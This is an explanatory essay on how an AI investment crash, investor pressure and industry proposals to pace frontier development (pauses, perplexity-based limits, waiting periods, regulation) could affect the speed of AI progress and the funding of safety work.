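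Forecasts of AI progress rely heavily on extrapolation. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Benjamin Todd's forecast that AI will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year. METR saw no sign of an important bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. METR wrote in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had in mid-July might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

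Laboratories that automated their research would still depend on investors, because AI agents run on chips. Automation could even strengthen the third link, because experienced human researchers are scarce, while a laboratory that can use AI agents instead needs only enough compute to run them. If funding fell, the laboratory would have to divide its chips among research agents, experiments, training and paying customers.

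## Expert arguments: what more money or a crash would do

AI has not had a crash since spending on it reached hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so nobody can measure what one would do. Investors, historians and people who study AI progress have to reason from how laboratories get and spend their money. They disagree mainly about the third link of the claim, that money and people speed up frontier development.

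### Why a crash could slow AI more than it slowed the internet

A reader commenting on an essay by Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, gave a short version of this case. The reader argued that compute and algorithms have improved exponentially because investment and the number of people in the field have grown exponentially. A crash would stop the growth in investment and probably in staff, so progress would slow. The reader thought phones were much less exposed to a crash. Apple held over $250 billion in cash in 2017 and had no good way to invest it, so a loss of outside money would hardly have delayed the next iPhone.

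The iPhone was ten years old by then, so the internet after 2000 is a fairer comparison. A start-up could improve a website with a few programmers and the cables that telecoms companies had already laid. But to build a much better model, a frontier laboratory usually needs more compute than it used for the last one.

The ties between AI companies could also make a crash deeper. *Is the AI stock bubble finally bursting?*, by the Financial Times columnist Katie Martin, cites a Bank for International Settlements finding that more than half of the investment in AI firms comes from other AI firms. A firm in trouble has less to invest in the others, which may be its customers. The International Monetary Fund fears that falling share prices, unpaid debts and missing revenue could all happen at the same time, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

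The historian Margaret O'Mara told Transformer that these ties reminded her of the American railroad boom of the 1860s and 1870s, which came before the panic of 1873 and a worldwide depression. In a depression, ordinary businesses would also cut their AI budgets, so deployment would slow along with research.

Some investors think the AI industry can't earn back what it is spending. In 2025 Harris Kupperman estimated that it would need $160 billion in revenue a year, for at least a decade, to break even on that year's capex alone. He later doubled the figure because data centres go out of date so quickly. At the time, even the lower figure was more than ten times the industry's revenue. By October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualised revenue of about $130 billion, so demand has grown much faster than his comparison suggested. But the industry also has to earn back its 2026 capex,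 which is far larger than 2025's.

### Why the effect could be modest

Todd's reader had expected lower investment and weaker AI to keep making each other worse. Todd replied that share prices can crash without investment falling much, because the largest technology companies' revenue depends little on the business cycle. He also argued that past investment has already paid for much of the coming growth in compute. If companies cut capex today, the effects might not appear for a couple of years, and by then new advances might have brought investors back. This second point persuaded the reader.

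Todd now has doubts about his first reply, because companies pay for more of their compute with debt and their capex is much larger relative to revenue. Pueyo (2026), in *Where Will AI Stocks Go from Here?*, reports that Google recently spent more cash than it earned for the first time. Google can still borrow a great deal, but a company that borrows has to persuade lenders as well as its own board.

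Falling compute prices are a separate reason to expect a small effect. A laboratory can cancel a training run within days, while the owner of a new data centre needs years of rent to recover its cost. If laboratories cut back, owners would probably lower their prices to keep the chips in use. A laboratory whose compute budget fell by 40% could rent 20% more compute than before if rents fell by half (0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2).

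The whole industry can't gain this way, because it can't rent more chips than exist. One laboratory can get extra compute only if customers or rivals give up theirs. Total research grows only if chips move from serving customers to running experiments.

Long contracts would also keep some laboratories from benefiting from low compute rents. Anthropic, for example, would still owe most of the money it has promised for compute. Start-ups, universities and rivals that had not signed such contracts would benefit more.

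A crash would also make skilled people cheaper to hire. Transformer points out that after the dot-com crash, developers were looking for work at lower salaries and the remaining investors chose more carefully. It still concludes that a crash would probably delay AI that matches people at most work, and that almost no published forecast allows for a crash.

### Short crashes and long ones

Both sides can be right about different crashes. The table follows a hypothetical industry that spends 100 units this year and had expected spending to grow by 60% a year. The last column gives the delay, which is how much earlier the industry would have reached its spending level after five years if there had been no crash.

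| What happens to spending | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 5 | Delay by year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It grows by 60% a year, as expected | 160 | 410 | 1,049 | None |
| It falls to 70, then grows by 60% a year | 70 | 179 | 459 | 1.8 years |
| It never falls, but grows by only 20% a year | 120 | 173 | 249 | 3.1 years |
| It falls to 70 and stays there | 70 | 70 | 70 | Over 5 years |

The sharp fall looks much worse than the slower growth after one year, but by the third year the slower growth looks worse, and the gap keeps widening.

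Todd's points about compute already paid for apply best to the second row. They apply much less to the last row, because chips bought before the crash would be nearly worn out or obsolete by year five. The slump after the expert systems boom of the 1980s was also a long one.

Spending could also return to its original path after a short scare, with almost no delay. In *Are we slowing down AI progress?*, the asset manager Invesco expects something like this, comparing the market's worries in September 2026 to the earlier alarms over DeepSeek and Kimi K3, which each caused some volatility and then passed. Invesco has a reason to be reassuring, because it manages money for people who own these shares.

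### Who would lead after a crash

A crash might affect which laboratories lead more than when the next breakthrough comes. In December 2025, The Straits Times' *Wall Street sees AI bubble coming* contrasted the technology giants, which had vast resources, with OpenAI, Oracle and CoreWeave, which needed outside money. At the time, OpenAI expected to burn $115 billion through 2029 before generating cash.

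If that money stopped, a richer company could hire OpenAI's researchers and buy its half-finished data centres. Meta could keep spending even if most of its shareholders objected, because its share structure leaves the formal decision to Mark Zuckerberg. Transformer notes, however, that he can't completely ignore the share price. Anthropic has no other business to support it, but it has so much cash that only a long crash would threaten it.

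Governments could also fund AI laboratories for reasons other than profit. When President Trump rejected a slowdown in September 2026, he said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. A government that believes this might not let its best laboratory close for lack of money. A state-backed laboratory in China would have the same protection, and a US stock market crash might hurt it less.

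Makers of open-weight models might gain because customers with less money look for cheaper products. In August 2026, open-weight models processed more than half of the text traffic at the developer platform Vercel, up from 13% in April, Yeni Şafak reports. But Anthropic received nearly two thirds of what customers spent there.

However, the followers depend on the leaders. Pueyo describes distillation, in which a company asks another company's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. If the leading laboratories stopped training better models, followers would catch up and then have nothing better to copy.

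### What a crash would say about progress

Investors might also sell because AI has stopped improving. The crash would then be partly caused by slower progress, and much of the slowdown that followed would have happened anyway.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that progress has stalled. She expects a crash in 80% of the cases where it has and in 30% of the cases where it hasn't. After a crash, the chance of a stall is

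(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 40%

The crash doubles her estimate of the chance that AI isn't improving, but she should still think AI is more likely than not to be improving. If she thought a crash was equally likely whether or not AI was improving, it shouldn't change her estimate.

The cause of a crash therefore matters. Martin suggests that the sell-off of November 2026 may have had a political trigger. In the US midterm elections, voters in several states backed measures to delay or restrict data centres. Frank Flight, a strategist at Citadel Securities, told clients that some projects would move to friendlier states, though finding new sites and power could delay them considerably. A fall in share prices for this reason is a warning that compute may grow more slowly, but it is almost no evidence of how good the latest models are.

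Share prices can fall while a company is still growing fast. The investor Sameer Bhasin told The Straits Times that such shares drop when growth stops accelerating. Competition can also wipe out profits without slowing the technology. Morningstar data show that the price of processing text with AI fell by 97% between the end of 2024 and the autumn of 2026, which is bad for sellers but very good for users.

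Anyone who would expect slower progress after a crash should also have expected somewhat faster progress when investors rushed in. A boom or a crash is weaker evidence about the pace of AI progress when interest rates or elections explain it.

### More progress or more copies

Extra money buys less progress when laboratories duplicate one another's work, and there are signs that they do. No paid model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has stayed ahead for long, and Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones. Because laboratories keep their methods secret, they probably also repeat one another's failed experiments.

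Rivals with similar models can still push the leader to move faster. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak, so a company in that position can't rely on older models for its income. When investors fund another competitor, they shorten the time each model earns money, and the leader has to train the next one sooner.

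This works only while the leader can afford it. After a 90% price cut, usage must grow tenfold to bring in the same revenue. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, thinks usage is growing fast enough that such a cut would not shrink total spending on AI. But Pueyo cites an estimate by the bank UBS that 60% of large companies are trying to reduce their AI bills. If they succeed, price competition will start to take money away from research.

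OpenAI's leaders think having several strong companies also keeps any one of them from becoming too powerful. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, say they want many companies to succeed, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. That benefit may justify duplicated research, even if the duplication doesn't speed up AI development.

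### Investors and the decision to wait

A laboratory that delays a model to make it safer loses revenue and perhaps its lead. Anthropic warned shareholders in its prospectus that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News, in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, that the company was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described the trillions of dollars at stake as a trap, according to Quartz.

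Critics can point out that the latest version of Anthropic's safety policy no longer commits it to slow down or stop on its own if it can't show that the risks are under control. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, lists this among the complaints of the critic Nathan Calvin, along with Anthropic's remark that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei replies with a list that includes delaying the Mythos model, refusing to sell to Chinese companies and supporting export controls, all of which cost the company money.

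The Mythos delay is the clearest test of a release decision. Anthropic, then still a private company, held the model back from February to June 2026. Amodei later said this had probably used up much of a several-month lead. Since its listing, Anthropic has announced a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model, from November to January.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* doubts that the second delay did much harm. Anthropic had already disclosed it to investors as a risk in October, nobody outside the company can check the original date, and the products that bring in revenue today came out on schedule. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% the morning the delay made headlines. Part of the rise may have come from index funds that had to buy the shares that day, but investors didn't treat a six-week delay as a disaster.

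Anthropic's founders also have some protection from shareholders. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as leaving them in control through a special class of share, so a shareholder who dislikes a delay can sell but can't easily overrule them. Anthropic's long compute contracts may put more pressure on release dates than its listing does, because it would still owe its suppliers if holding back a model left it earning too little.

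A company also loses less by delaying if its rivals delay too. According to Mowshowitz, the prospectus presents slowing frontier AI development as a step for the whole industry, not for Anthropic alone.

### Proposals to slow down together

The Decoder reported that in June 2026 Anthropic called on the large laboratories to slow down or pause frontier research, and that OpenAI suggested an international body that could slow AI development. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that Anthropic had reportedly filed for its stock market listing days earlier.

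Amodei made a fuller proposal in September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted outside evaluators in every laboratory, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, and eventually talks with authoritarian governments. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him. China's leader, Xi Jinping, called the idea a "Cold War playbook", according to The Algorithmic Bridge. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed an accord on superintelligence, which Trump described as morally binding. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that the accord is not legally enforceable.

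OpenAI had a competitive reason to want common rules. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), it stopped training and testing its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, and says that this hurt its competitive position. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. The limits could rise as safety methods improved.

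#### Measuring a limit

OpenAI suggests basing the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The idea comes from its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who thinks AI could help drive fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* reports. If a model gives the correct next piece of text a probability p, then

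perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

A model that gives two correct pieces of text probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4. On average, it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely continuations. A better model has a lower perplexity.

Pachocki accepts that laboratories will find it hard to compare their figures and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A laboratory could therefore use such reasoning to make a model much more capable without crossing the limit. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures for its own models, because those figures come from the company's internal code.

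#### Anthropic's plan for a law

Amodei set out principles for a law in a second essay, hours before OpenAI published its proposal. He would let a government agency block a model that passes a capability threshold without corresponding safety improvements, and he prefers this to a cap on compute. He names no thresholds, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. He also wants laboratories to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successors, except for safety work.

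If a laboratory normally produced a new generation every six months and did nothing during a 90-day wait, each generation would take about nine months. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with the previous model. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait.

Amodei still calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would get ahead. Some critics want much stricter limits. Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes several of the principles but worries that a company could satisfy the rules on risk reports and testing without becoming safer.

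Tech Trenches argues that a newly listed company with $81 billion from investors can easily afford the evaluators and waiting periods the law would require, while a smaller laboratory trying to reach the frontier can't. If so, the law would slow progress partly by keeping new competitors out.

#### The antitrust objection

Competition law normally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products, because customers lose when companies stop competing. Amodei acknowledged in September that coordination would be legally difficult and require a US government exemption, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). A law would avoid much of the problem, since each company would be obeying a regulator and wouldn't need a deal with its rivals.

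Any effective limit could also reduce investment. Invesco sees better models and wider adoption as the two main sources of demand for compute, and a real slowdown would threaten the first. Money affects the pace of AI, but investors also decide how much to spend based on the pace they expect. Invesco doubts that the laboratories will slow down much, which may be one reason the proposals have not worried investors more.

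### What a crash would do to safety work

A crash that slowed frontier AI development would give researchers more time to make AI safe, and cheaper chips would let universities run experiments they can't afford now. But with less pressure to release products, some researchers would look for new methods that need less compute or data. If they found one while idle chips were plentiful, progress could resume suddenly.

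Todd has pointed out that many people who donate to AI safety hold much of their wealth in AI shares, so a crash could reduce donations just when safety researchers needed them. It would also reduce the value of the stock Anthropic recently contributed to a public benefit fund.

A safety team at an AI lab brings in little visible revenue. In recent months, Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from teams that train and run its models, and is moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). A company that has over $100 billion can do that much more easily than one that is about to run out of money. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but Bengio and colleagues note that most such efforts remain voluntary, so a company in financial trouble could drop them.

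A crash could also weaken support for regulation. Todd expects that people who had warned about powerful AI would look foolish for a while and that new laws would seem less urgent. A crash caused by debt or interest rates would be a poor reason to think the laws were less urgent, but politicians might draw that conclusion anyway.

O'Mara is more hopeful, and told Transformer that the Great Depression led to rules that many people credit with helping America's later growth. But many of those rules dealt with banks and the sale of shares, because that was where people had lost their savings. After an AI crash, lawmakers might first regulate circular financing and hidden debt, and that would protect investors without making any model safer. Rules on data centres have a better chance of surviving a crash, because voters who object to having one nearby care about electricity and water, whatever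 happens to share prices.
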